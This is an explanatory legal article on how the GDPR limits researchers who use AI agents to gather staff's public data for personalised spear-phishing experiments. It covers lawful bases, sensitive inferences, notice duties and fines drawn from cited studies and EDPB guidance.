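# Data-protection limits on harvesting personal data for AI-personalised spear-phishing experiments

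## What an AI-personalised phishing experiment does with personal data

Phishing is fraud by message. The attacker disguises an email as something ordinary, such as a password reminder or an invitation, so that the recipient clicks a link, opens a file or hands over a password. Generic phishing uses the same text for everyone, while spear phishing tailors the message (the lure) to one recipient (the target), using details such as that person's job, colleagues or interests. For years, someone had to look up those details and write each lure by hand, which limited how many could be sent. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now do both for a few cents per email.

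Security researchers measure how well AI-personalised phishing works by sending harmless lures to real people and counting the clicks. They need personal details to put in the lures. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, limits how researchers may collect and use those details.

### Why researchers run these tests

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, cites an estimate from Barracuda Networks, a company that sells email security, that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. If AI makes tailored messages nearly as cheap to produce as generic ones, that 0.1% could grow, and organisations would like to know how much worse off they would be. Earlier studies mostly left the question open, because the researchers either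 sent everyone the same AI-written text or wrote personalised lures and never sent them to the targets. The answer would also help organisations make practical decisions, such as whether to include personalised examples in staff training and how much to reveal on a staff web page.

Researchers want to measure the personalisation advantage, which is how people respond to personalised lures compared with how similar people respond to generic ones. They usually measure response by the click rate, the share of recipients who click the link. In a test at a German university, Czybik and colleagues found that recipients clicked the link in roughly 10% of delivered personalised lures and roughly 4% of delivered generic ones.

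*Artificial Scams*, Maroni's master's thesis from Milan, supports the same conclusion with a much smaller experiment. Maroni sent one lure to each student in two groups of 28. Eight clicked in the personalised group (28.57% of emails sent) and one in the generic group (3.57%). The comparison is loose, since the personalised group had volunteered for the study and the generic group came from the university's phishing awareness programme. The differences within the personalised group are more useful here. Half of the 14 students whose lure matched their interests clicked, against one of the 14 whose lure had an irrelevant or generic topic. None of the five students addressed by the wrong name clicked. Five is a very small sample, and if names made no difference, all eight clicks would still fall among the other 23 students about one time in six. But a wrong name plausibly makes the recipient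 suspicious, which is why researchers want real, accurate details about their targets.

### Following the details through an experiment

Suppose a university in an EU country wants to compare personalised and generic lures on 1,000 of its staff. The research team plans to look people up on the open web using an AI agent, a language model that can run searches and open pages on its own. The team collects some of the data, meaning that it copies them from a place where they already exist. It infers other data, meaning that a model or a person draws a conclusion that appears on no page. It observes the rest by recording what the staff do.

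The team starts with a list of work email addresses, which it can request from the personnel office or take from the public staff directory. Either way, the team collects the addresses and the university holds them. Most addresses already reveal a name and an employer. Czybik and colleagues also guessed some addresses from common names. These were inferences until confirmed, and the researchers checked them against search results.

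The agent then searches for each address and saves the pages it finds. In the German experiment, the researchers kept the first five results per person, about 20,000 pages for 4,010 people. All of this is collected data, and much of it concerns other people, because a staff listing names the whole department and a search for someone with a common surname returns pages about strangers. The team stores the pages on its own server, but the search company receives the staff addresses as queries.

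To compare the two kinds of lure fairly, the team would have to search for information on all staff, including the half who will only get generic lures, which need no profiles. This is because only about half of the German university's employees had any public information under their address, and people with a public presence may treat email differently from people without one.

Next, a model reads each page alongside the address and keeps the passages that seem to concern the target. The passages are collected data, but their link to the target is an inference, and often a wrong one. Maroni tested the matching on email addresses whose owners were already known. The system found the right LinkedIn profile 57% of the time and the right Facebook profile 12% of the time. When it had to choose a full name, it was right in about half of cases. A wrong match attaches false information to the target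 and leaves the university storing a stranger's details for no reason.

Who holds the data at this stage depends on where the model runs. Czybik and colleagues used their own machines, partly to meet the partner university's privacy requirements. A team that uses a hosted AI service also sends the pages to the company that runs it.

The model uses the surviving passages to write the profile, a short summary of the target's role, affiliations and interests. Most of the inference happens at this step. The model can infer that the target is a keen hiker from a few photographs of mountains, or their religion from a mention in a parish newsletter. Errors from earlier steps carry over into the profile. Maroni's system picked a topic that suited the profiles it had found in 85.5% of cases, but the topic suited the actual person in only 50.5%. Even where every detail has been public for years, the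 profile is a new record that the university holds.

The model uses the profile to write a lure that includes some of the person's details, whereas the generic lure contains nothing about the recipient. Somebody should read the lures before they are sent. Czybik and colleagues checked every email by hand and withdrew four. In the 1,000-staff experiment, at least one of the recipient's colleagues would learn what the search found by doing this check.

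A mailing platform, often a commercial one, receives the addresses and lures and reports whether each message arrived. This report is the first item of observed data and can show, for instance, that a mailbox no longer works.

Each lure contains a link with its own random string, and a click opens a landing page that logs the visit. If the team keeps a list that connects strings to names, it has a record, held by the employer, of which employees fell for a phishing email. Staff would probably mind this more than anything else in the files. If the team keeps no such list and counts clicks only by group, the record may no longer identify anyone. Czybik and colleagues kept only anonymous click counts.

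The final step is the debriefing, in which the team uses the addresses once more to write to everyone and explain the test. It may add a questionnaire, which collects data directly from the staff. It may also offer to show people what it found. Maroni did this by running the search again for anyone who asked (two people did), which meant collecting their data again. After the debriefing there is little reason to keep the profiles. The plan in the German experiment was to permanently delete both the profiles and the addresses at the end of the study.

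### What the GDPR covers

Article 4 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), commonly called the GDPR, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. It defines processing as practically anything done with that data, from collection and storage to consultation and erasure. The experiment's whole data flow therefore counts as processing. This includes wrong guesses, because a false statement about a named employee still relates to that employee. Pseudonymised data, such as a click log whose strings the team can trace to names through a separate list, also remain personal data.

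The GDPR's definition of personal data covers information on the open web, because it depends on whether the information relates to a person, regardless of who can see it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national data-protection authorities agree common guidance, takes this view of scraping, the automated extraction of information from web pages. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft of 7 July 2026, warns that scraping can give an organisation a very detailed picture of people who usually know nothing about it. The draft concerns private organisations that gather training data for AI models, so it does not directly address a university agent that looks up one named employee. That gap hardly matters here, because the rule comes from the regulation itself. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals,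 likewise advised its readers not to expect the authorities to place "publicly available" data outside the GDPR.

The regulation exempts a natural person who acts "in the course of a purely personal or household activity", such as looking up a new neighbour out of curiosity. The exemption does not cover a university, because a university is not a natural person. Nor does it cover a student who runs the agent at home for a degree or a publication, because that work is not purely personal.

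Responsibility lies with the controller, the body that decides why and how to use the data. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), the controller is normally the university, not the individual researcher, although a researcher with no affiliation can be a controller. The EDPB took comments on these guidelines until 25 June 2026, and they were still a draft in early December.

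A processor handles data on the controller's instructions. The mailing platform would usually be a processor, and so would a hosted AI service that does only what the university tells it to. If the AI company used the staff pages for its own purposes, it would become a controller for that use. The university also can't avoid data-protection law by replacing names with codes before it sends the pages. According to Mondaq's *Think your data is anonymous?* (2026), a commentary on another EDPB draft from July 2026, data that the controller can trace back to a person are personal data for its processor too.

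Every use of personal data needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6, which include consent and legitimate interests. Which basis fits the use of someone's public profile is a separate question. Special category data, which reveal things like health, religion, political opinion or sexual orientation, need a further justification under Article 9. The EDPB counts sensitive facts inferred from other data as special category data, so inferring a target's religion from a parish newsletter can require that justification even if the target never mentioned a faith.

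On top of this, Article 5 of the European Union's regulation contains seven principles that apply whatever the lawful basis.

| Principle | In the 1,000-staff experiment |
|---|---|
| Lawfulness, fairness and transparency | The university needs a lawful basis and must be open with staff about the data, which is hard to square with a test that relies on surprise. |
| Purpose limitation | A profile made for the experiment cannot turn up later in a promotion decision. |
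| Data minimisation | The agent may keep only what the lures require: a research topic perhaps, a home address hardly ever. |
| Accuracy | The team must take every reasonable step to correct or erase false details, such as those of a namesake. |
| Storage limitation | Identifiable data must go once the purpose no longer requires them, though research can justify a longer period. |
| Integrity and confidentiality | The profiles and lures need strong protection, since a thief could use them in a real attack. |
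| Accountability | The university must be able to demonstrate that it did all of this. |

The GDPR's rules are somewhat easier for research. Data can be stored for longer, and reusing them for research is presumed compatible with the purpose for which they were first collected. The EDPB's June factsheet, *Scientific research* (2026), describes this flexibility as conditional on safeguards for the people concerned. Research on public posts still needs a lawful basis. In one of the EDPB's examples, an institute studying a dialect on social media must analyse the risks and adopt safeguards before it can rely on legitimate interests.

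The project must also be genuine research. The EDPB's April draft gives six indicators: a systematic method, ethical standards, verifiable results that the team shares, independence, the aim of adding to general knowledge, and some prospect of doing so. A university team that has a research plan and an ethics review and intends to publish a paper should satisfy them. A security office that sends the same emails only to train staff, and shares the results with nobody, probably would not. Since phishing experiments often run inside awareness training, as the German one did, a team needs to know whether each piece of data serves research or training. The test may change if the EU's legislators adopt a proposal to define scientific research in the GDPR, which they have yet to negotiate. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published on 27 November 2026, addresses that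 proposal.

### Four ways to get the details

Scraping is only one way to obtain personal details, and the alternatives matter legally as well as scientifically. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (2026), final since 10 November 2026, a controller cannot rely on legitimate interests if a less intrusive method would reasonably achieve the aim just as effectively. A university that wants to scrape details about its staff therefore has to explain why a less intrusive substitute would not work as well.

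The first way is to scrape personal data without asking. The agent looks up the staff, and each person receives a lure based on their own data. This comes closest to what an attacker does. It is also covert research, in the sense that nobody tells the targets individually beforehand that the team is using their data. The research is still covert if staff receive only a general notice that phishing training is coming, as the German staff did.

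Alternatively, the team can recruit volunteers, who either fill in a profile with details they are happy to see in a lure or let the agent search for information about them, as Maroni's 28 students did. Volunteers know to expect a lure, and people who sign up for a phishing study may not be typical of the staff.

A third option is to write lures using real people's data and show them only to others. Czybik and colleagues describe two projects in which researchers wrote lures from real public profiles, one using those of more than 600 members of the UK Parliament and the other using 200 public Instagram accounts. In the first, the emails were never sent to the politicians. This avoids deceiving the targets, but the researchers still collect and combine the targets' data. Other people who rate such a lure can judge whether it looks convincing, but they have no personal connection to the details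 in it.

Finally, the team can target synthetic personas, each with a made-up name, job and interests. The agent then has no real person to look up. Stand-in readers judge the lures or play the recipient, and their answers may still be personal data. The EDPB recommends in its draft on scraping that controllers consider synthetic data before they collect any real data.

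## The legal ground for collecting someone's public profile

Before the agent starts searching, the university must choose one of the six lawful bases in Article 6 of the GDPR and be ready to defend its choice. The EDPB notes that no basis ranks above the others. Three of them do not fit this experiment. An employment contract does not require the employer to read its staff's social media. "Vital interests" does not apply because nobody's life depends on the experiment. A law that requires organisations to train staff against phishing would be unlikely to require them to compile profiles. That leaves consent, a task in the public interest and legitimate interests.

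The university already holds the staff address list. In its April draft on research, the EDPB accepts that a controller reusing its own data for research can often keep the original legal basis, unless that basis was consent or a legal obligation. But the university is collecting the web pages for the first time, so it needs its own legal ground for them, whatever ground the websites had for publishing them.

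### Consent

In its July draft on scraping, the EDPB says that putting data on a page that everyone can open does not amount to consent to scraping for a specific purpose. Nor does the absence of a robots.txt file, in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. Consent has to come from the person and cover a stated purpose, so covert research cannot rely on it. The German staff who heard that phishing training was coming had not given consent.

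The university could ask its staff for consent, but consent must be freely given, which is doubtful when one side has power over the other. The EDPB's April draft gives convicted people, pupils, and unemployed or disenfranchised people as examples, and advises against relying on consent if there is any doubt. The list doesn't include employees, but the EDPB's general guidelines on consent from 2020 treat consent given to an employer as problematic for the same reason. A lecturer on a one-year contract who receives the request from the personnel office may well worry about who will see a refusal. Consent would be easier to defend if researchers from another institution ran the study and never told the employer who had declined. Compensating participants for lost earnings would not normally undermine their consent, but a payment that made up a significant part of someone's income could.

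Asking for consent also warns people about the phishing test. One possible remedy is to recruit a panel of staff who agree once to research on email security and receive the lure months later. The EDPB allows "broad consent" to a defined area of research, but only where the researchers do not yet know their exact purposes. It also expects them to publish details of each project as it develops, so that people can withdraw. A team that has already planned a phishing test and wants to keep it quiet does not fit these conditions. It can withhold the date of the lure, but it must tell people that it will build one from their details.

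An ethics committee may also ask for consent, which is separate from consent under the GDPR. Ethical consent is agreement to take part in a study, and is meant to protect the participant's dignity and integrity. The GDPR does not require it, though it can serve as an extra safeguard, and a form that satisfies the committee may not meet the GDPR's conditions for consent. A volunteer can agree to receive deceptive emails while the university relies on a lawful basis other than consent to process their data. If the committee waives consent because the study needs deception, the university still needs a lawful basis. A team that wants both kinds of consent can ask for them on the same form if the two requests are clearly distinct.

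### A task in the public interest

A public university will usually look first to Article 6(1)(e), which covers tasks in the public interest. It can rely on this basis only if EU or national law gives it the task. The EDPB lists provisions meant to assign such tasks, including ones in Finland's Data Protection Act, France's Research Code and Sweden's law on higher education. Such a law may authorise research in general terms, so the team does not need a statute that mentions phishing. A private university can use the same basis if the law covers its activities.

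A public university may be unable to rely on legitimate interests, because public authorities cannot use that ground when they process data to perform their own tasks. The GDPR does not define "public authority", so whether a university is one depends largely on national law. If it is, research is plainly one of its tasks, and it cannot justify the processing by arguing that science is a legitimate interest. If national law is also too narrow to cover the experiment under the public-task ground, the university may be left with consent and the difficulties just described.

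The public-task basis covers only processing that is necessary for the task and proportionate to it. A university that could answer its question with volunteers would struggle to show that profiling 1,000 unsuspecting employees was necessary.

If the university also uses the experiment's emails to train its staff, it is acting partly as an employer, and a law that authorises research may not authorise that. The team should then identify a separate legal basis for the training. This matters most for the click data, because researchers need only group totals, whereas a training office might want to know who clicked.

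### Legitimate interests

A private university, a company or an AI laboratory will more often rely on legitimate interests. Under the EDPB's final guidelines, the controller must pass three tests and document its assessment before it starts. Foley & Lardner's *No More Default Setting* (2026), a law firm's summary of those guidelines, adds that each purpose needs its own written assessment. A company that planned both a publishable experiment and a training exercise would therefore need two assessments.

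Under the first test, the interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Measuring how much personalisation raises click rates, so that organisations can decide what to put on their staff pages, should pass. "Improving cybersecurity" is probably too vague. Foley & Lardner note that the EDPB considers even "combating fraud" insufficient when a controller tells people which interest it is pursuing. Speculative interests also fail, as in the EDPB's example of a newspaper that keeps former subscribers' details in case it launches another magazine. A laboratory that kept the staff profiles it had collected for a follow-up study it had not yet planned would have the same problem.

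The second test is necessity, which means the team must have no equally effective, less intrusive alternative. Whether one exists depends largely on the research question. If the team wants to know whether a model can compile an accurate profile, volunteers can let the agent search for them and then check the result. If it wants to know whether a model can write a plausible email from a set of biographical facts, it can use invented facts. The case for scraping without asking is strongest when the team wants to know how unsuspecting people respond to messages that use their own details.

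Even that case depends on how much a warning changes people's behaviour. If volunteers click at about the same rate as people who have had no warning, the university has a less intrusive method that works just as well, and covert scraping fails the test. If a warning changes their behaviour considerably, volunteers are not an equally effective substitute. The lawyers need the researchers to tell them which is true, but the researchers may have proposed the experiment because they do not know yet. A sensible assessment would cite whatever evidence exists on the substitutes and explain what the substitutes cannot measure.

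The necessity test applies to each source as well as to the experiment as a whole. The EDPB suggests in its scraping draft that narrower collection criteria may be crucial to passing it. If the agent needs only the university's own website and public lists of publications, the team would have to justify every further search. The fact that an attacker would run the same search is a justification only if the experiment is meant to measure what an attacker gains from it.

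The third test weighs the controller's interest against those of the people concerned. According to the EDPB's April draft, a controller can often give significant weight to genuine research, whether or not it is done for profit. The employees' control over their own data and the experiment's effects on them count on the other side. Foley & Lardner mention the feeling of losing control or of being constantly monitored, as well as decisions that recipients of the data might make. Both are easy to imagine when an employer compiles the profiles.

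Much depends on what people can reasonably expect. The EDPB's scraping draft lists several things to consider, among them the type of website, who published the data, any technical barriers, and the relationship between the person and the controller. Applied to one lecturer, these can give different answers for different pages:

- She wrote her university web page to tell strangers about her research. She can reasonably expect strangers to read it, and perhaps to write to her about it.
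- She posted photographs on a social network where only people who log in can see them. The EDPB suggests leaving such pages out of the collection as a way of reducing the impact on people.
- A sports club published her name in a list of members. She may not know that the page exists, and she did not choose to publish it.

Even the first page leaves the question open, because staff can expect people to read it without expecting their employer to use it in a deceptive email. Mentioning security research in the staff privacy policy would not change that. Foley & Lardner explain that telling people about a use does not in itself make it something they can reasonably expect, and neither does common practice in an industry. Criminals already scrape the same pages, which makes the research more valuable but is little evidence of what staff expect of their university.

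The team can still find out what people reasonably expect by consulting organisations that represent them, as the EDPB suggests. In the running example, that could be the staff council, which could discuss the plan in confidence months before the team sends any lure. If the council is appalled, the university has learned something about those expectations with little disruption to the experiment.

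Safeguards can also tip the balance if they go beyond what the law already requires. Foley & Lardner's example is an unconditional opt-out before the activity starts. The university could offer all staff a standing opt-out from research that uses their public details, without announcing a particular test. The people who opt out may be the wary ones, in which case the click rate among the rest would overstate the rate for all staff. The comparison between personalised and generic lures would still be fair, because the recipients of both would come from the same remaining pool.

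A private university would have a good case if it used only work-related details from pages its staff had written themselves, offered an opt-out and kept the profiles away from managers. Its case would be much weaker if it let an agent search the whole web for anything that might make a person click. The EU reform now under negotiation would probably not change this. According to European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut*, the latest text, from 2 October 2026, would state that developing and operating AI can serve a legitimate interest, but would keep the three tests.

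### What counts as scientific research

The extra weight given to science applies only to genuine scientific research. The GDPR does not formally define the term, so the best guide for now is the six factors in the EDPB's April consultation draft, which could still change.

An activity that meets all six factors is presumed to be scientific research. If one is missing, the controller can still argue that the work qualifies, but must justify this. The table applies the factors to a university study, an AI laboratory that tests its own model's phishing ability and keeps the results, and a company that sends simulated phishing to train its staff.

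| Factor | University study | AI laboratory's unpublished evaluation | Company's staff training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic method, with a hypothesis or stated objective | Yes. It compares two random groups under a research plan. | Usually. The laboratory follows a fixed protocol so that it can compare models. | Rarely. The company counts clicks but tests no hypothesis. |
| Ethical standards of the field | Yes, if an ethics committee reviews the deception. | Uncertain. It depends on who reviews the test and whether they can stop it. | Uncertain. Company policy is not research ethics. |
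| Verifiable results that others can criticise | Yes. The team publishes its methods and results. | No, while everything stays inside the company. | No. |
| Independence and qualified researchers | Yes, unless a sponsor controls the design or publication. | Partly. The staff are qualified, but the company may choose the questions and block publication. | No. Managers decide what to test. |
| Aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing | Yes. | Mixed. The main aim may be to decide whether to release a product. | No. The aim is to protect the company. |
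| Potential to add to knowledge or apply it in a new way | Yes. | Often, though outsiders learn nothing from it. | Hardly ever. |

The university study is the easy case, although outside funding could complicate it. Legal 500's *The Concept Of Scientific Research In Data Protection Law* (2026) describes a 2013 Finnish case about a study funded by a pharmaceutical company. The Supreme Administrative Court accepted that such funding does not by itself make a study unscientific, but it upheld a refusal to give the researchers access to register data, partly because of the sponsor's influence. The case concerned older Finnish rules, not the GDPR, but a university whose experiment is funded by a phishing-training vendor should expect similar questions. It would help if the contract let the researchers publish results the vendor disliked.

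It is harder to say whether the AI laboratory is doing scientific research. The main problem is secrecy. The profit motive is no obstacle in itself, and the laboratory's evaluation may be more careful than many published experiments. The EDPB allows legitimate limits on sharing, such as trade secrets, and lets researchers share their results later. A laboratory could reasonably withhold the lures and the software while publishing the design, the number of people and the click rates. If it publishes nothing and has no plan to, its claim to be doing science looks weak.

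An AI laboratory could take a better route by organising its phishing study like the project in one of the EDPB's examples. There, a start-up that wants to study bias in AI models partners with a university faculty, submits the project to the university's ethics board, and publishes a peer-reviewed paper with the faculty. The EDPB counts this as research even though the start-up may profit from the findings.

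Staff training looks more like the EDPB's counterexample, in which a retailer's own marketing experts analyse customers' purchases to plan its marketing, and the retailer shares nothing. Calling a training campaign "a study" would not change its character, though a research team could build a proper experiment around one.

An activity that fails the test for scientific research can still be legal. Legal 500 notes that the controller loses the special rules for research and has to justify its processing under the ordinary ones. The company can still argue that it has a legitimate interest in protecting its systems. But it has to show that this interest outweighs those of its employees without the extra weight given to science, and it would struggle to explain why training needs details from an employee's private life.

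### Sensitive facts and sensitive guesses

For special category data, such as data on health or religion, the university also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9, which otherwise prohibits their use. Article 10 restricts data on criminal convictions, which an agent could easily find in a local newspaper. The university could use such data only if the law authorised it or an official authority controlled the processing.

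The prohibition applies to inferences, such as a religion guessed from a parish newsletter. According to the EDPB, it also applies to the data that make the guess possible. The EDPB cites, among other judgments, a 2022 case about Lithuanian rules on publishing officials' declarations of interests. The EU's Court of Justice held that the name of an official's partner could indirectly disclose the official's sexual orientation. A language model that reads twenty pages about one person will easily make such connections, even if nobody asks it to.

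Three exceptions might help a phishing experiment. The first, explicit consent, is realistic for volunteers but rules out covert research. The second covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", and it applies only if they intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the data available to the general public.

Two of the EDPB's examples show when data count as manifestly public. In one, political scientists collect opinions that politicians have expressed on social media and in the press, which are manifestly public because the politicians published them on purpose. In the other, a psychology institute wants health information from young adults' social media profiles. It first confirms from the platform's settings that a profile becomes public only if the user actively chooses this. It then replaces the direct identifiers with codes, informs the users through the platform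 and gives them a chance to object.

A covert phishing team could copy the check on the settings, but telling the users beforehand would reveal the experiment. A post by a friend or relative also does not count as the target's own decision to publish. When someone does publish one sensitive fact, the team cannot treat everything else in the same category as published, so a lecturer's post about her asthma does not cover her other diagnoses.

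The third exception, in Article 9(2)(j), is for research under EU or national law. The EDPB lists provisions in Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Iceland, Italy and Sweden but has not assessed them. Such laws must be proportionate and provide specific protections for the people concerned, and their conditions differ. Section 27 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act requires the research interest to considerably outweigh the person's interests, while the Swedish provision is part of a law on ethical review. A team needs to check that the law covers its type of institution and project. Even if it does, the team has to show that it needs the sensitive fact, and an ordinary fact would do for most lures.

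### An agent finds a charity run

Suppose the agent searches for a lecturer and finds the results of a ten-kilometre fundraising run for multiple sclerosis research. The page gives her name, her time and the amount she raised. The model flags this as promising because people tend to care about the causes they run for.

The team cannot safely assume that the entry is ordinary data, because a reader could use it to deduce something about her health. The page reveals little on its own, since she may have the disease, her brother may have it, or a colleague may have talked her into running. The problem is much clearer when the model writes in her profile that she "may have multiple sclerosis", because that is a statement about a named person's health. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, so it covers a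 wrong guess too.

The team then looks for an exception. The lecturer has not consented, and she has not manifestly made anything about her health public, because the organiser published the results. If she had written on an open blog that she was diagnosed three years ago and was running to raise money, she might well have manifestly made her own diagnosis public. But if she had written that she was running for her mother, the post would reveal the illness of her mother, who had made nothing public.

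A national research law might still permit the use, but the team would have to explain why it needed to mention the disease. It probably couldn't, because "Takes part in ten-kilometre runs" is also a personal detail and works without mentioning health. The sensible course is either to keep the hobby and delete the charity's name from both the stored copy and the profile, or to drop the page altogether. Even if the law allowed a lure about the disease, an ethics committee would have good reason to refuse it, because the email might reach someone who had just been diagnosed.

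This does not fully solve the problem, since the agent had to open the page before anyone could see what was on it. The EDPB discusses a similar difficulty in its scraping draft, drawing on a 2019 judgment in which the Court of Justice applied the prohibition to search engines only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The EDPB thinks this reasoning can be relevant to developers who pick up sensitive facts incidentally while scraping training data, provided they cannot tell in advance how much sensitive data they will collect, take precautions beforehand, and delete any they still collect.

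A phishing team cannot safely rely on this argument. The EDPB confines it to activities that resemble a search engine's, and the draft covers only AI training by private organisations. The agent may resemble a search engine while it searches for the lecturer's name, but not once a model reads the results to describe her. The team can then easily detect sensitive facts, and any it includes in the profile are no longer incidental. The precautions are still worth copying. The team can exclude sites about illness, religion or party politics, tell the model to ignore sensitive facts, and delete any as soon as they appear.

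### Fines for using online profiles

Regulators have fined researchers for using public posts. In the summer of 2018, French Twitter users were arguing about Alexandre Benalla, an aide to President Macron. EU DisinfoLab, a Belgian non-profit that studies disinformation, examined who was behind the unusually large number of tweets. According to the Autorité de protection des données's *Décision quant au fond 13/2022* (2022), the study used data on 55,000 accounts and sorted more than 3,300 of them into four groups by political community. The organisation and one of its volunteers, a university researcher, also put spreadsheets of the underlying data online. Some included account names and users' descriptions of themselves.

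The French data-protection authority, the CNIL, received more than 200 complaints and enquiries. People complained about both the political profiling and the spreadsheets. The Belgian authority, which led the case, first proposed a warning and a reprimand. The CNIL objected that the number of complaints, the sensitivity of the data and the seriousness of the breaches called for a fine. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR penalties, lists final fines of €2,700 for the organisation and €1,200 for the researcher. Both entries cite the rules on lawful basis and special category data, among others.

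The Belgian inspectors criticised the organisation's handling of the study because, among other things, it could not produce an analysis of its legitimate interests, had carried out no impact assessment and had no privacy policy. They also said it had no lawful basis for publishing the spreadsheets. D'hulst, a commentator quoted by JWG, thought that an impact assessment would at least have shown the need to replace the names with codes. A phishing team can do all this before it starts, with little loss to the research.

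The authority also fined the researcher himself. It treated him as jointly responsible for the study because he had volunteered to write it and had chosen the software that collected the tweets. He alone was the controller for the files he shared through his personal Twitter account without the organisation's approval. A doctoral student who posted a folder of staff profiles to support a paper could end up in the same position, even if the university was the controller for everything else.

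This case does not mean that researchers always need consent to use public profiles. EU DisinfoLab had classified people by their politics, and named data had ended up on the open web, both of which a phishing experiment can avoid. But a phishing experiment is harder to justify in another respect, because it deceives the people it has profiled, which EU DisinfoLab did not do.

The second case concerns visibility settings. KASPR, a French company, sold a browser extension that gave its customers contact details for people whose LinkedIn profiles they visited. Its database held about 160 million contacts. In December 2024 the CNIL fined the company €240,000. Among other breaches, the CNIL found that KASPR had no lawful basis for collecting the contact details of users who had limited who could see them. Those users could not reasonably expect a company to collect the details anyway.

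KASPR was selling access to a huge commercial database, so it could not claim the weight that the EDPB gives to science, and a study of 1,000 staff would intrude on far fewer people. The finding about restricted details also doesn't settle what a researcher may do with a page that is open to everyone. But the point about privacy settings applies directly to an agent that logs in through a researcher's LinkedIn account, because the agent may see details that the target shares only with contacts. The team should not treat those details as public merely because its software can read them.

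Buying the details from a data broker would not avoid the problem. According to Foley & Lardner, the EDPB's final guidelines cite a 2026 court ruling that a buyer cannot rely on legitimate interests to obtain data it knew, or ought to have known, someone else had collected unlawfully. A university that wanted to buy its staff's private phone numbers would therefore have to ask the seller where they came from, and abandon the purchase if it got no convincing answer.

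## Telling people about the data without spoiling the test

If the university tells the lecturer that its researchers have searched the web for her, compiled a profile and will use it in a phishing test, she will check every email carefully for weeks, and the experiment will measure how well forewarned people spot phishing. If the university says nothing, she can't object, correct details that belong to someone else with her name, or ask for anything to be deleted, because she doesn't know the profile exists.

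The GDPR normally requires the controller, here the university, to tell people what it does with their data. How long it may wait to tell them depends on where it got each piece of data. Article 14, which covers data from other sources, has an exception for research, but Article 13, which covers data collected from the person, does not.

### Details from the open web

In an Article 14 notice, the controller must tell the lecturer who it is, what it wants the data for, its legal basis, who receives the data, how long it keeps them and what rights she has. It must also say what kinds of data it has and where they came from, including whether the source was public. For her, the data might be a list of publications from the university's website and race results from a running club's.

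The university must give this notice within a reasonable period, and at most one month after it obtains the data, as Cassar (2026) notes in *Body Cameras And The GDPR*. Article 14 also sets two deadlines that can fall earlier. If the university uses the data to communicate with the person, the notice is due by the first message, and if it plans to disclose the data to another recipient, the notice is due by the first disclosure.

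The deadline tied to the first message is the awkward one, because the first message that uses the data is the lure. The disclosure deadline may fall even earlier if the team sends the pages to a hosted AI service, since the GDPR's definition of a recipient is wide enough to include a processor. A team that searched on 2 March, sent the lures on 16 March and explained everything on 19 March would meet the one-month limit, but it would still need an exception to the first-message deadline for the three days after the lures went out.

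The EDPB says controllers should interpret the exceptions in Article 14 narrowly and not use them routinely. Two of them apply when telling people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Neither covers the staff, since the university has a working email address for each of them. They may cover strangers whose details the agent picks up by mistake, such as a dentist in another city who shares the lecturer's surname. The university may have no way to contact him, and searching for his address would add to the data it holds about him. It should still put general information on a website and delete his page as soon as it notices the mistake.

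### When researchers may stay silent

The most important exception for a phishing test applies where notifying people individually would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. In its April draft, the EDPB accepts that telling people can introduce bias, and that this risk may justify covert research. It also calls such research a serious interference with people's rights and sets conditions for it.

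Withholding notice from people must be strictly necessary, which is a separate requirement from needing their data. A team that only wants to know how accurately a model can compile profiles doesn't need to surprise anyone, so it could tell the staff before it starts. There is a much better argument for withholding notice if the team is measuring clicks, but only until staff have had time to respond to the last phishing message.

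The team also needs safeguards, such as an ethics review or someone who monitors how it uses the data. According to the EDPB, it should either publish information about the processing or tell each person as soon as doing so would no longer damage the research. But the GDPR lists making the information public among the measures a controller must take when it relies on this exception, so a careful team would do both.

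The EDPB illustrates the exception with a study of reports that teachers, medical staff and police officers make to social services about suspected child abuse. If the researchers told the suspected parents, the parents would object and the study would fail. The researchers therefore do not tell them, but they obtain ethical approval, replace names with codes, store the data securely and limit how long they keep the data.

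A phishing team stays silent for a different reason. It fears that people would behave differently if they knew, not that they would refuse. It also cannot copy all the safeguards, because a lure needs the target's real name, but it can still replace names with codes in the click log and keep the profiles on a server that managers cannot access.

The EDPB wants public information to reach as many of the people concerned as possible, and suggests websites, notices in places they visit regularly, local media and bodies such as trade unions. But reaching more people also means warning more of them about the experiment.

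If every employee reads a general notice that the university studies phishing, the click rate may fall in both groups, but the comparison between them can stay fair. Telling staff that researchers may build emails from their public web pages, however, could make them suspicious of personalised lures in particular, which would shrink the effect the team wants to measure. Yet leaving this out would hide what staff most need to know. The team could publish the full description months ahead without giving the week, the supposed sender or the topic.

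### Details from volunteers

When the university collects data from a person, Article 13 requires it to give the notice at the time of collection. The article's only exception is for information the person already has. eh.at's *Cameras just became a transparency problem*, a law firm's note, points out that Article 13 has no general exception for cases where notice would be disproportionate or impractical.

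The GDPR lets countries limit certain rights for research, including the rights to see one's data and to object, but this does not extend to the duty to inform people. A country could restrict that duty under the GDPR's general provision on restrictions, but only through a specific law with its own safeguards.

Suppose the team recruits 200 staff for a "survey on work and leisure", asks about their hobbies and next conferences, and uses the answers in lures. Article 13 requires the team to state the real purpose when people fill in the form. The cover story would breach that duty even if an ethics committee had approved the deception and the team explained everything a week later. But a team that copied the same hobbies from staff web pages could lawfully wait until after the test to tell people, if it met the conditions for covert research.

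There is some logic to Article 13's requirement that a team tell volunteers the purpose when it collects data from them directly. The team is already talking to them, so telling them takes little effort, and asking questions under a false pretext adds a second deception to the first. But the result is perverse for research ethics, because it gives a team that needs surprise a reason to scrape data rather than ask for it. The necessity test favours asking, but Article 13 weakens that argument, because volunteers who have to know the purpose may be a poorer substitute for people who don't.

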